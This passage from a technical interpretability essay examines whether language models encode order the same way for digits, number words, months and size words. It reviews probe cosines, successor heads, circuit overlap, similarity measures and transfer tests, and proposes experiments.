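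The model seems to have treated I, V and X as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet. Combined with the domain of "1", they gave 9, 22 and 24. V also gave "second", "Tuesday" and "February", as if the code contained only the last digit of 22.

The recombined vectors did worse when Gould and colleagues passed them through the successor head, which should turn a recombined "March" into "April". The head produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs, but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations. Some of its wrong answers were Roman numerals, such as "VII" and "VIII", so the position part of a numeral still contained information about its domain. This information affected the head's output but not the decoder's, so position and domain are less completely separated than the decoding results suggest.

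### Modulo-10 features

A number modulo 10 is its remainder after division by ten, so 2, 12 and 32 all equal 2 modulo 10. Gould and colleagues broke the same vectors down with a sparse autoencoder and found ten features that correspond to these remainders. The feature for 2 is present in "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February".

A probe was trained only on the numbers from 0 to 500 to sort tokens into ten classes by their remainder when divided by ten. It then correctly classified 94 of 102 tokens drawn from number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days, whereas guessing would get about ten right. This is direct evidence of a shared code, because the probe could not have memorised items from domains missing from its training data.

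The eight failures were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", V, X and XV. Three of the seven days failed, so the evidence for days is weak. "January" may have failed because it has the same remainder as "November", and the feature for 1 behaved like "November".

The days and months have more in common with ordinary decimal numbers than with numbers grouped by the domains' own cycles of seven and twelve. A probe trained on numbers to identify remainders after division by 10 got 4 of the 7 days and 10 of the 12 months right. A probe for division by 7, also trained on numbers, got none of the days right, and one for division by 12 got 8 of the months.

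Gould and colleagues then used the features to change what the head produces. They took the vector for "fifth", subtracted a multiple of the feature for 5 and added the same multiple of the feature for 7. As expected, the head then produced "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Months needed a multiple twice as large. The researchers chose it by trying a range of values and checking the output, so 53% may slightly overstate how well the edits work.

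Edits meant to produce a smaller digit mostly failed. For example, changing the 5 in "35" to a 3 gave a high score to "43" instead of "33". In general, successor heads favour items later in the list over earlier ones, and the modulo-10 features do not account for this.

Edits also failed for days and letters, where the features had no clear relation to the head's output. This may be a problem with the features rather than evidence that days and letters have separate codes. Most of the autoencoder's training tokens were numbers, and the Roman numerals combined correctly with both days and letters in the decoding test.

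### Shared circuits for continuing a sequence

The successor head experiments cover a short path through the model. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied the whole of GPT-2 Small as it continued sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt described people born in February, March and April, then broke off after saying another person was "born in". The researchers removed one component at a time and left it out if the rest of the model kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The remaining components form a circuit for that task.

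The three circuits shared several attention heads. Removing head 9.1, a successor head, lowered performance by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Another head detected neighbouring months or numbers that were in the right order. The model seems to compute the next item mostly in a shared MLP, because the right answer usually became its top prediction only after that MLP.

Lan and colleagues also ran each task on the circuits for the others. Performance here is the model's preference for the correct next item over the last item in the prompt, as a percentage of the full model's preference:

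| Circuit | Numerals task | Number words task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Unrelated grammar task | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The number circuits are sufficient for continuing a sequence of months, but the months circuit is not sufficient for continuing a sequence of numbers. This would make sense if continuing months mostly used the components that continue numbers.

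Head 9.1's behavior also fits a shared position code. Given "February", it tends to produce "third" instead of "March". Its three strongest outputs for "August" were a fragment of "eighth", "eighth" itself and "ninth". The head appears to keep a month's position but lose the fact that it is a month, which other components must restore. However, the next ordinal was among its top five outputs for only 31% of months.

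In Llama-2-7B, each circuit had between 80 and 90 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and all three circuits shared 16 heads. That is a small part of each circuit, but three random sets of 86 heads would share only 0.6 on average. Some of the 16 may be useful for almost any task. Removing the heads in the months circuit made the model fail at all 50 two-digit additions, while removing 100 random heads made it fail at only 33% of them. A circuit for an unrelated task would show how much overlap to expect from such general heads, but Lan and colleagues included that comparison only for GPT-2 Small.

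### Numerals and number words in ALBERT

*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* compares the words "zero" through "twenty" with the numerals 0 through 20, using the vectors that ALBERT assigns to tokens before any processing. On a plot of the first two principal components, the words and numerals formed separate clusters, and the values increased in the same direction in both. This resembles two parallel lines, one for each domain.

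A two-dimensional plot can make unrelated directions look parallel. If the gap between the clusters takes up one dimension, only one is left to show order. Even if the numerals and the words increase along perpendicular directions, the remaining axis could be a mixture of the two, and then both clusters would increase in the same direction on the plot about half the time. The study found similar plots for all eight versions of ALBERT. These include four separately trained sizes, so if there were no shared direction, the plots would agree by chance roughly one time in sixteen.

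This is modest evidence, and it comes from the easiest possible case for finding a shared direction, since "7" and "seven" mean the same thing. The study also examined "first" to "tenth" and words from "hundred" to "trillion", but it analysed each list separately, so those results do not show whether the lists share a direction.

### Little sharing between depth, indentation and position

Bassi and Tomar provide the main evidence against a general position code. In Gemma-2-2B, the features shared across their tasks mainly detected a value of zero. If the model had a code for every position, the tasks should also have shared features for 1, 2 and 3.

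They also found little overlap in attention heads across tasks. For each task, they ranked heads by how much each head rearranged the distances between the average activations for different values, such as different levels of indentation. The top-20 lists for any two tasks had between zero and eight heads in common, and no head was on all four lists in any model.

An overlap of eight heads is more than chance would predict. Two random lists of 20 heads would share about two on average in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, and 0.35 in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152. The overlap is well above chance for at least one pair and absent for others. A head that strongly rearranges the items also isn't necessarily one that reads their position, and a successor head could produce the next item in a sequence without appearing on these lists.

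Bassi and Tomar's tasks are also quite different from the domains in the successor head experiments. "March" is always the third month, but the model has to compute the depth of each closing bracket. A model could have a code for the positions of named items without using it for brackets and indentation. Their results are good evidence against a single code for everything that comes in order, but little evidence about whether months and numbers share one.

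### Why a shared code conflicts with low cosines

If the position-plus-domain formula held exactly, two domains with the same positions would have the same probe direction. Averaging the formula over the items in a domain gives

h̄_s = p̄ + d_s

where p̄ is the average position vector. Subtracting this from the original formula removes the domain part:

h(i, s) − h̄_s = pᵢ − p̄

If two domains share a position code and have the same positions, subtracting each domain's average activation leaves the same vector at each position. A ridge probe's constant b absorbs that average, so its weights depend only on the ranks and these vectors. The two probes therefore have identical weights at any given penalty, and the cosine between them is 1. This holds whether the position vectors lie on a line, a circle or neither.

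Singh found cosines below 0.2. These cosines and the exact formula cannot both hold for the same activations and positions. There are several ways to reconcile the findings, and the most specific one concerns the lists.

#### Different ranges

The digits in Singh's test run from 0 to 9 and the months from 1 to 12. Suppose a model marks both with a modulo-10 code whose ten position vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. "0" and "October" then have the same position vector, as do "2", "February" and "December". But "0" is the lowest digit, while October is one of the last months, so the same vector pushes the two probes in opposite directions. The cosine depends heavily on which items the lists include:

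| Digits | Months | Cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | January to December | 0.13 |
| 1 to 9 | January to December | 0.50 |
| 1 to 9 | January to September | 1 |

These values are almost the same for very light and very heavy penalties, so even a fully shared modulo-10 code could produce a cosine below 0.2 between Singh's digits and months. Nobody has shown that Qwen2.5-1.5B uses such a code, and real position vectors are unlikely to be exactly at right angles. But repeating the comparison with only "1" to "9" and "January" to "September" would be easy.

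#### A small shared part

The domains may also share only part of their code. Suppose the activation pattern for each domain, the direction from the reverse regression, is the sum of a shared vector c and a vector of the domain's own. If the domains' own vectors have the same length a and all three vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the patterns is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + a²)

A cosine of 0.15 would then mean that 15% of each pattern's squared length is shared. That could be enough for the modulo-10 probe, which succeeds whenever the right class gets the highest of ten scores, even if the scores differ much less for months than for numbers. A successor head could likewise use only a small shared part. Noise in the probes could lower the cosine further.

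#### Different stages and models

Gould and colleagues split the output of the first MLP, which is one update to a token's activation. Singh used the whole activation, which also contains everything else the model has stored about the token. A position code could be prominent in the update but make up only a small part of the whole activation.

The shared code may also appear at a different token, where Singh's single-word inputs would not reveal it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found it at the last token of a question. When they copied part of the layer 18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. The copying produced the expected month about as often as the model answered ordinary month questions correctly. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14.

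Models may also differ in which attention heads they rely on to continue ordered sequences. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested how three models with about a billion active parameters continue days, months, ordinals and numbers. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points, while disabling five candidate successor heads lowered it by only 2. In Pythia 1B, disabling the candidate successor heads had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 38 points compared with 28 for the previous-token heads.

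This is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears. Disabling five random heads in the same layers as Pythia's candidates lowered accuracy by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Xu also chose the candidates by which tokens they attend to, not by whether they turn an item into the next one, so the candidates may not include the real successor heads. None of the three models was a Qwen model.

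#### Size words without fixed positions

A position code makes no clear prediction for size words. Singh's list runs from "tiny", "little" and "small" to "enormous" and "gigantic", but people don't learn "small" as the third size. Adding "minuscule" at the start would move all the other words up one place without changing their meanings. Gould and colleagues used only sequences in which each item has a fixed place and a definite successor.

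This greatly reduces the conflict. A single cosine is likely to be meaningful only for digits and size words, and a position code gives little reason to expect that pair to share a direction. We would expect digits and months to share a code, but the cosine is a poor way to detect it. Qwen2.5-1.5B may well have a shared position code for numbers and months and a separate direction for size.

The fourth premise is therefore not true in general, because low cosines between probes do not rule out a shared position code. The evidence for a shared code is good for numbers, number words, ordinals and months, and weaker for days and letters. Most of it comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main exception.

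### Running both analyses on the same activations

To settle the matter, one could run both analyses on the same activations, in Pythia-1.4B and in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Four domains have nine matching items each: "1" to "9", "one" to "nine", "first" to "ninth" and "January" to "September". At each layer, the researcher would subtract each domain's average activation and set one domain aside. Averaging the other three at each position gives an estimate pᵢ of the position vectors. If xᵢ is the centred activation of item i in the remaining domain, the shared fraction is

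Σ xᵢ · pᵢ / Σ ‖xᵢ‖²

This fraction is 1 if the position-plus-domain formula is exact, and 0 on average if the domains have nothing in common. It involves no trained maps, so it avoids the memorisation problem. Shuffling the positions in the held-out domain would show how far from 0 the fraction can get by chance. The researcher would then fit Singh's probes to the same 36 activations and compare the probes' directions.

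| Shared fraction | Cosine between probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High in both models | High in both | Singh's low cosines came from the choice of items |
| High in both models | Low in both | The probes miss a code that the domains share |
| High in Pythia only | High in Pythia only | The two models represent order differently |
| Low in both models | Low in both | Successor heads rely on a small shared part, or on separate codes |

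One could apply the same analysis to nine size words, arranged in order of size. If the shared fraction were near 0 for size words and high for months, that would support a position code that covers only sequences with fixed places.

The Roman numeral results show why an intervention is also necessary. Recombined vectors decoded correctly but usually failed in the successor head. A researcher could replace the position part of "March" with that of "5" and prompt the model for the next month. If it outputs "June" instead of "April", it uses the same position code for digits and months.

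## Similar arrangement in different subspaces, and transfer between domains

The fourth premise can fail even without a shared position code. Two domains might have the same arrangement, such as an evenly spaced row, in different subspaces. A probe fitted on one domain might also order another domain's items correctly, even if the two domains' probe directions are nearly orthogonal. Singh accepts the first possibility, describing digits, months and sizes as following "the same low-dimensional, rank-aligned geometry" in different subspaces, but does not test transfer.

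### Three measures of similarity

In the earlier example of orthogonal lines, the first three digits are at 1, 2 and 3 on the first axis, and the first three months are at 1, 2 and 3 on the second. The cosine between the two lines is 0, but the spacing is the same. Three common measures give different results for this case.

Subspace overlap is the share of one domain's variance that lies along the main directions of the other. If v₁ to vₖ are the first k principal components of domain A, then for domain B

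overlap = Σⱼ (variance of B along vⱼ) / (total variance of B)

The digits and the months vary along different axes, so their overlap is 0.

Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to another, then adds up the squared distances that remain:

disparity = the smallest value of Σ ‖sRxᵢ + t − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are matching items, R is a rotation, s a scale and t a shift. A quarter turn and a shift put the three digits exactly on the three months, so the disparity is 0.

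Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of A's coordinates and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible across matching items, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the example, the digits' first coordinate and the months' second both run from 1 to 3, so their correlation is 1. This method is more flexible than Procrustes analysis because it also allows stretching and shearing.

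### The numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) applied all three measures to the numbers 1 to 9. They wrote five sentences for each of several tasks, such as counting, comparing, adding, and naming the next number. They took the number's activation three quarters of the way through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

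In the mathematical model, the overlap between two tasks was mostly below 0.2, but was 0.36 to 0.42 between naming the next number and naming the previous one. The average canonical correlation was still between 0.80 and 0.90 for most pairs of tasks. Across all the models, the average Procrustes disparity was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when Hu and colleagues shuffled the number labels. They conclude that the tasks use separate subspaces but preserve the relations between the numbers.

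Singh's low cosines would be compatible with a shared arrangement if digits and months behaved the same way, but Hu and colleagues compared tasks within one domain. The digit "3" enters the model as the same vector in every sentence, whereas "3" and "March" enter as different vectors. Their nearest comparison to one across domains was between numerals and number words, which formed separate but roughly parallel patterns. They relied on plots for that comparison.

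The low overlap is also hard to interpret, because it comes from individual sentences instead of an average for each number. Suppose the choice of sentence accounts for 80% of the variance in each task and the number for 20%. Even if two tasks placed the numbers identically, their overlap could be only about 0.2, because their sentences differ. Measuring the overlap between two halves of the same task's sentences would show how high the overlap between tasks can get.

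Evidence from more varied kinds of order gives less support for a common arrangement. Bassi and Tomar found one-dimensional curves when the token alone determined the value. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the arrangements had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

### Matches that require no sharing

Any two rows of evenly spaced points match perfectly if they have the same number of points. If the digits in one model and the months in another both lay on evenly spaced lines, their Procrustes disparity would be 0 even if the models were trained separately. So if two domains satisfy the first premise, that each lies on a line, a good match between them adds almost no information.

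Uneven spacing affects disparity less than one might expect. On the usual scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match. Four points at 1, 2, 4 and 8 have a disparity of only 0.08 from four points at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Shuffling the numbers shows that the match depends on pairing each number with itself, which rules out a match due only to the method's flexibility. But two unrelated rows in the same order would also pass this test.

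Hu and colleagues do not state their disparity scale, but if it is the usual one, their shuffled values also imply that most of the arrangement was not a line. They got at most 0.273 after shuffling, while nine evenly spaced points on a line average 0.875. Shuffling affects some other arrangements less. For example, nine points that are all equally far apart match perfectly in any order. The numbers may be arranged partly like this, with a smaller ordered component that explains the rise in disparity after shuffling.

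The canonical correlations are even weaker evidence, because small samples inflate them. With nine numbers and five sentences, each task has about 45 activations, which vary in 44 dimensions after we subtract their average. Suppose we keep k principal components for each task. Each component assigns one value to every activation, so we can treat it as a direction in this 44-dimensional space. A random direction in that space has, on average, k/44 of its squared length inside the other task's k-dimensional subspace. The average squared canonical correlation between unrelated tasks is therefore k/44. This average is the similarity index that *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) defines for canonical correlation analysis.

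Matching the activations by number raises the score further. If each task separates all nine numbers, the differences between them can fill eight dimensions. Canonical correlation analysis can then find eight correlations near 1 even if one task arranges the numbers in order and the other scrambles them, because some linear map takes any nine such points to any other nine. The table shows the approximate average canonical correlation in both cases, assuming that the components retain all eight dimensions in the second:

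| Components kept | Unrelated activations | Numbers distinct, order unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Hu and colleagues kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance on average, but they do not say how many. They also report no shuffled baseline for the canonical correlations, so their values of 0.80 to 0.90 could be only slightly above what we would expect without any shared order.

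In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the claim that larger models converge on similar representations. They built a baseline by holding one model's activations fixed, shuffling the items in the other's, and recomputing the similarity many times. After they corrected for this baseline, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, although the models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

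### Predicting items left out of the fit

A map between two subspaces is more convincing if it predicts items it was not fitted on. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested this in people in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*. They recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while 21 patients used a joystick to chase prey on a screen. The neurons tracked the positions of both the player and the prey.

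The subspaces for the positions of the player and the prey barely overlapped. Ten principal components explained 70.7% of the variance in the activity patterns for the player's position but only about 10% to 12% for the prey. A linear map from the player's subspace to the subspace for the prey the player later caught had an R² of 0.40 on the data used to fit it and 0.29 on held-out conditions. The fit was worse with shuffled data, so flexible fitting alone does not explain the map.

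Testing a map on held-out items is still not enough to show sharing in a simple ordered domain, because a map fitted to eight evenly spaced digits and eight evenly spaced months will also predict the ninth month from the ninth digit. Applying the map to a new domain would be more informative. For example, one could use several hundred numbers to fit a map from their activations in counting sentences to their activations in sentences about the next number. If the same map worked for months without refitting, the model would be transforming both domains in the same way. One could also compare the match between digits and months in one model with the match between digits in that model and months in another, and only a better match within the model would suggest sharing.

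### Cross-condition generalisation and parallel directions

According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), many similarity measures amount to comparing the best linear readouts of two representations. Each readout is fitted to its own representation, so their weights can differ. Transfer is a stricter test because the same weights have to work in both domains.

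Neuroscientists call a version of this test cross-condition generalisation. They test a decoder on conditions that were absent from its training data, whereas ordinary held-out testing draws the training and test data from the same conditions. For ordered domains, applying the digit probe to months is a cross-condition test, while a leave-one-out test on digits is an ordinary held-out test.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) show in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* that a decoder can be accurate on the types of trial it was trained on but fail on others. They trained monkeys to respond to four images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder could tell from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex which rules applied, with an accuracy of about 0.9, but its accuracy fell to chance on types of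 trial left out of training. In another prefrontal area, shortly before an image appeared, accuracy was also about 0.9 and fell only to about 0.8 on the new types of trial.

Bernardi and colleagues also define a parallelism score, which needs no probe. For digits and months, a simple version would take the difference between a high item and a low one in each domain and compute the cosine between these differences:

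cos(h("9") − h("1"), h("September") − h("January"))

With eight conditions, they paired the four on one side of a distinction with the four on the other, which gave four directions. They averaged the cosines between these directions for each of the 24 possible pairings and took the highest average. For digits and months we already know which items belong together, so we don't need to take a maximum, which would only raise the score by chance.

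Parallel directions don't guarantee transfer. Suppose the low and high digits are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the low and high months are at (5, 1) and (7, 1). The parallelism score is 1, but a classifier trained on the digits would put its boundary at 1 on the first coordinate. It would call both months high and be right only half the time. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that transfer can fail if the test items are much closer together than the training items, or if noise tilts the classifier away from the line between them.

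The correlation between a probe's predictions and the true ranks avoids the boundary problem, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation. In the example, the digit probe still predicts a higher value for the high month than for the low one.

A linear map can also predict one set of activity patterns well from another when a classifier doesn't transfer between them. Chericoni and colleagues used the patterns for the prey the player caught to predict those for the prey that escaped, with a held-out R² of 0.85. Yet a classifier trained to tell left from right for the caught prey was only 26% accurate for the escaped prey. This is worse than guessing and suggests that the direction from left to right was roughly reversed, which a linear map can correct but a fixed classifier can't.

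### Transfer between nearly orthogonal directions

Transfer can also succeed when the cosine is low. Take the earlier noise model, hᵢ = s rᵢ u + εᵢ, in which the noise εᵢ is equally strong in all d dimensions. Let w be the direction of a probe from another domain, with length 1 and cosine c with the encoding direction u. Its reading of item i is

w · hᵢ = c s rᵢ + w · εᵢ

The first part rises with rank and has variance c²s²V, where V is the variance of the ranks. The second part is noise. Only 1/d of the total noise variance E² lies along any one direction, so its variance is E²/d. If rank explains a share q of the domain's variance, the correlation between the reading and the true rank is

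c√q / √(c²q + (1 − q)/d)

With d = 1,536 and q = 0.30, a cosine of 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.93. The probe picks up only 1% of the variance due to rank but less than 0.1% of the noise, so the order remains clear.

| Cosine with the other domain's axis | Correlation if rank explains 30% | Correlation if rank explains 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
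| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

All of these cosines are within Singh's range, so we cannot tell from the published values whether the digit probe would put the size words in order.

However, the first row shows that good transfer does not necessarily mean that two domains share a direction. A cosine of 0.026 is the typical size for two random directions in this space, and it still gives a correlation of 0.55 in absolute value. At this cosine, c² = 1/d, so the formula reduces to √q. This does not depend on the number of dimensions, so unrelated directions would transfer just as well in a larger model. About half of such pairs would give a negative correlation.

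Transfer correlations therefore need to be compared with those that random directions produce. The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that an unrelated probe's output doesn't depend on rank. With ten items, a correlation above 0.63 is significant at the 5% level under that test. But if rank explains 30% of the variance, about a third of random directions would exceed 0.63 in absolute value, and the correct threshold would be about 0.88.

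Shuffling the target's ranks after applying the probe gives roughly the same threshold as the usual test, so it has the same flaw. Shuffling the digits' ranks, refitting the probe and applying it to the months has the opposite flaw, because real sharing could look like chance. With ten digits and a 30% share, the refitted probe typically still has a cosine of about 0.45 with the digits' true encoding direction. If the months share that direction, the refitted probe will also order them almost perfectly, either forwards or backwards.

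A better control is to number ten unrelated words arbitrarily, such as animal names, fit a probe to those numbers and apply it to the months. Repeating this with many lists would show how well unrelated probes order the months in that model. Bernardi and colleagues similarly moved the average activity for each condition to a random position and measured generalisation again.

In real activations, the noise along the probe direction could be ten times the average, in which case a cosine of 0.1 would give a correlation of 0.63 instead of 0.93. The control with unrelated words partly accounts for this because its probes come from the same model.

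Predictions can also be poor when the correlation is high. Suppose a digit probe points along the digits' encoding direction, consecutive months are as far apart as consecutive digits, and the cosine between the month and digit encoding directions is 0.1. The predicted rank then rises by only about 0.1 per month. Even if the predictions are shifted to have the correct mean, R² is about 0.19, although the correlation is 0.93. A study of transfer should therefore report both correlation and R².

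### Decimal and scientific notation

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides some evidence on transfer between two real sets of items. They gave models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580, and fitted ridge probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the activation of its last token. Numbers in the two notations look very different but measure size on the same scale, so transfer should be easier here than between digits and months.

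In Mistral-7B, a single probe fitted on both decimal and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998 on held-out numbers. But a probe fitted only on decimal notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimal notation. A probe fitted on both can succeed by adding two orthogonal directions together, so its high R² doesn't show that the notations share a direction.

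Whether 0.56 and 0.34 indicate a shared direction depends partly on how Yuchi and colleagues calculated R². They treat it as equal to the squared correlation, which is true for an ordinary regression on its own training data but generally not for transfer. If their transfer values are squared correlations, unrelated directions might produce them. Suppose the logarithm of size explains 30% of the variance in each notation and the noise is equal in all directions. About 27% of random directions would then reach 0.34, and about 8% would reach 0.56. If size explains only 5%, fewer than 1 in 500 would reach even 0.34. Yuchi and colleagues don't report how much of the variance size explains, or a chance level.

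If the R² values instead measure prediction error, the evidence for overlap is much stronger. For an R² of 0.56, the predicted logarithm would have to rise by at least 0.34 for each unit increase in the true logarithm, and for an R² of 0.34, by at least 0.19. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would rarely overlap enough to produce such increases, unless the target notation's activations were much more spread out.

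The imperfect transfer is not clear evidence for separate codes either. The last token of 5.7 × 10² is the exponent, which by itself gives the number's size to within a factor of ten. A probe fitted on scientific notation can therefore do well using features of the exponent tokens, which may be of little use for decimals. Yuchi and colleagues make a related point when they call the single-notation probes underdetermined, because each was fitted on only one kind of data. Such a probe could combine a direction that both notations share with cues from its own notation, and fail to transfer because of those cues.

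The models compared two numbers in the same notation perfectly, but when the notations differed, Mistral-7B was only 50% accurate, no better than guessing. A linear classifier fitted to its activations was 96% accurate on the same comparisons. Mistral may lack a common code it can use, but it almost always chose the second number whatever the values were, so the format of the question may have been the main obstacle.

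A researcher could test for a shared direction by fitting one probe on decimals and scientific notation together, then applying it to numbers written as words, such as "five hundred and seventy". If the first two notations had unrelated directions, there would be no particular reason for the sum of those directions to work on the third. Transfer well above that of probes fitted to arbitrary properties would be evidence for a direction that all three notations share.

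## What would count as a general-purpose representation of order

The fifth premise is that a model has no general-purpose representation of order if its activations for digits and months have nothing in common. Whether this is true depends on how much a representation must share across domains to count as general-purpose. Singh denies that Qwen2.5-1.5B has a single "ordinality" direction, but a model could lack one and still represent order in largely the same way across domains.

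### Four claims about sharing

The strongest claim is that every domain encodes order along the same axis. The earlier example of parallel lines fits this claim, because digits and months both move along (1, 0, 0) as rank increases.

A weaker claim is that the domains share a subspace that encodes position. In the example of shared positions plus a label, digits and months use the same plane. But the step from first to second points in a different direction from the step from second to third, so no single axis represents order.

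An even weaker claim is that one mechanism works on the separate codes of several domains. In the example of orthogonal lines, digits vary along the first axis and months along the second, so they share no position code. A later layer with the weights (1, 1, 0) can still compute which of two digits comes later, and which of two months.

The weakest claim is that the domains share only an arrangement. For example, one group of attention heads might compare digits and another might compare months, each reading from a separate line along which the items are evenly spaced. The arrangements would match, but disabling either group would not affect the model's answers about the other domain.

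This ranking is only rough, since one mechanism could serve a line and a circle, and two mechanisms could read the same position code. But a cosine near zero has a different meaning for each claim:

| Claim | What a near-zero cosine shows | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | Evidence against it, if the first three premises hold | Move a size word's activation along the digits' direction and see whether the model's comparisons change |
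| One position code | Little, because the cosine also depends on which items are in each list | Replace the position part of "March" with that of "5" and ask for the next month |
| One mechanism | Nothing, because the claim allows separate codes | Find a component using digits, then disable or steer it in questions about months |
| Same arrangement | Nothing, because rotating one domain changes the cosine but not the arrangement | Fit a map on one domain and apply it to another |

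Arranging two ordered concepts in the same way shouldn't by itself count as a general-purpose representation, because two separately trained models can both arrange items in an even row while sharing no code or mechanism. Hu and colleagues use a looser standard, arguing that what a model shares between tasks is the geometric relations between numbers.

A single mechanism is harder to define. The weights (1, 1, 0) are the sum of the digit readout (1, 0, 0) and the month readout (0, 1, 0), so one could equally call them two mechanisms stored in one place. The case for a single mechanism is stronger if a change learned from one domain has the predicted effect in another.

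### One addition mechanism for numbers, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues provide evidence of this kind. To find where Llama-3.1-8B does the addition in questions such as "six months after August", they ran separate DAS searches for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. All four pointed to the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the question.

They then looked for the MLP neurons whose output overlaps most with the subspace holding the answer. Their threshold selected 28 neurons for ordinary sums, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours were also among the 28, except one for hours. Switching off these 28, about 0.2% of the MLP, lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the MLP's other neurons lowered it only to 86%.

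The shared neurons behave in the same way across tasks, which suggests that they don't implement a separate mechanism for each one. For example, one neuron responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". Feucht and colleagues also fitted probes to ordinary sums and used them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours towards chosen values. They had to make the changes ten times as strong as the signal they replaced, which suggests that the probes captured only part of what later layers use.

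The fifth premise therefore does not always hold. Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle at the month tokens, but it uses the same neurons to add months as it does to add ordinary numbers.

It is less clear whether Qwen2.5-1.5B does the same. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model. They did not test size words or questions such as "Which comes first, March or May?" Qwen models may also share representations less. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested whether number-tuned neurons respond alike to a number in digits ("17") and in words ("seventeen"). The correlation was about 0.7 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but the match was weaker in Qwen.

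### Whether training should favour sharing

We might expect training to favour a shared axis because it saves weights, or separate axes because they prevent confusion, but both expectations are based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

In the minimum-norm argument, a readout of length 1 puts neighbours 1 apart, and the squared lengths of the items in a four-item order sum to 5. Two such orders total 10 whether their readouts point in the same direction or at right angles, so minimising the norm gives no reason to prefer a shared direction. Singh does not claim that independent orders share an axis.

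The result changes if training also penalises the readout weights, as ordinary weight decay does. A readout of length a allows neighbours to be only 1/a apart, so the squared lengths for one order sum to 5/a². With separate readouts, the total is

2a² + 10/a²

This is smallest when a² = √5, which gives 8.94. If both orders lie on one axis, they need only one readout, and the total is

a² + 10/a²

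The minimum for a shared axis is 6.32, which is 29% less than for separate axes. For K orders of equal length, sharing an axis divides the total by √K, so the total for nine orders would be a third of what it is with separate axes.

The saving comes from sharing an axis, not from using one list of weights. If the orders lie at right angles, a combined readout such as (1, 1, 0) still requires the full length along both axes, so the total is again 8.94. If the axes have a cosine of c, the smallest total with one readout is 8.94/√(1 + c).

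#### Interference in "3 March"

Sharing one direction becomes a problem when a single activation has to hold two ranks, as the activation at the end of "3 March" might for the day and the month. If the ranks add along one axis, "3 March" gives 3 + 3 = 6 and "1 May" gives 1 + 5 = 6, so later layers could not tell the two dates apart. The same problem could arise with digits and size words, which also occur together, as in "3 large eggs".

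If the axes differ, the model can recover both ranks by making each readout perpendicular to the other domain's axis. This requires longer readouts as the axes get closer, and the total becomes 8.94/√(1 − c²):

| Cosine between axes | One readout, ranks never together | Two readouts, both ranks in one activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| 0.2 | 8.16 | 9.13 |
| 0.5 | 7.30 | 10.33 |
| 1 | 6.32 | Impossible |

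Interference rules out a single axis in this case, but it only slightly favors exact right angles. A cosine of 0.2 raises the total in the last column by only 2%, while it lowers the total for a common readout by 9%. The average of the two columns is lowest at a cosine of about 0.3. The best cosine for a real model would depend on how often it needs to do each task, so 0.3 is not a prediction for Qwen.

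A model can also avoid interference without having separate codes for the words themselves. "3" and "March" have their own tokens, and attention heads could copy their ranks into different subspaces when combining them. Hu and colleagues suggest that separate subspaces prevent interference between number tasks, but they did not test whether forcing the subspaces to overlap caused more errors. Singh's inputs contained one item at a time, so avoiding interference is a weaker reason to expect separate axes there.

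#### Links such as "March is month 3"

Text also contains direct links between domains, such as "March is month 3" and dates written as "15/03". A model with a shared position code can convert "March" to "3" by changing only the domain label, without learning a separate map between the two codes. Sharing may save little, since a single small matrix can map one straight line onto another.

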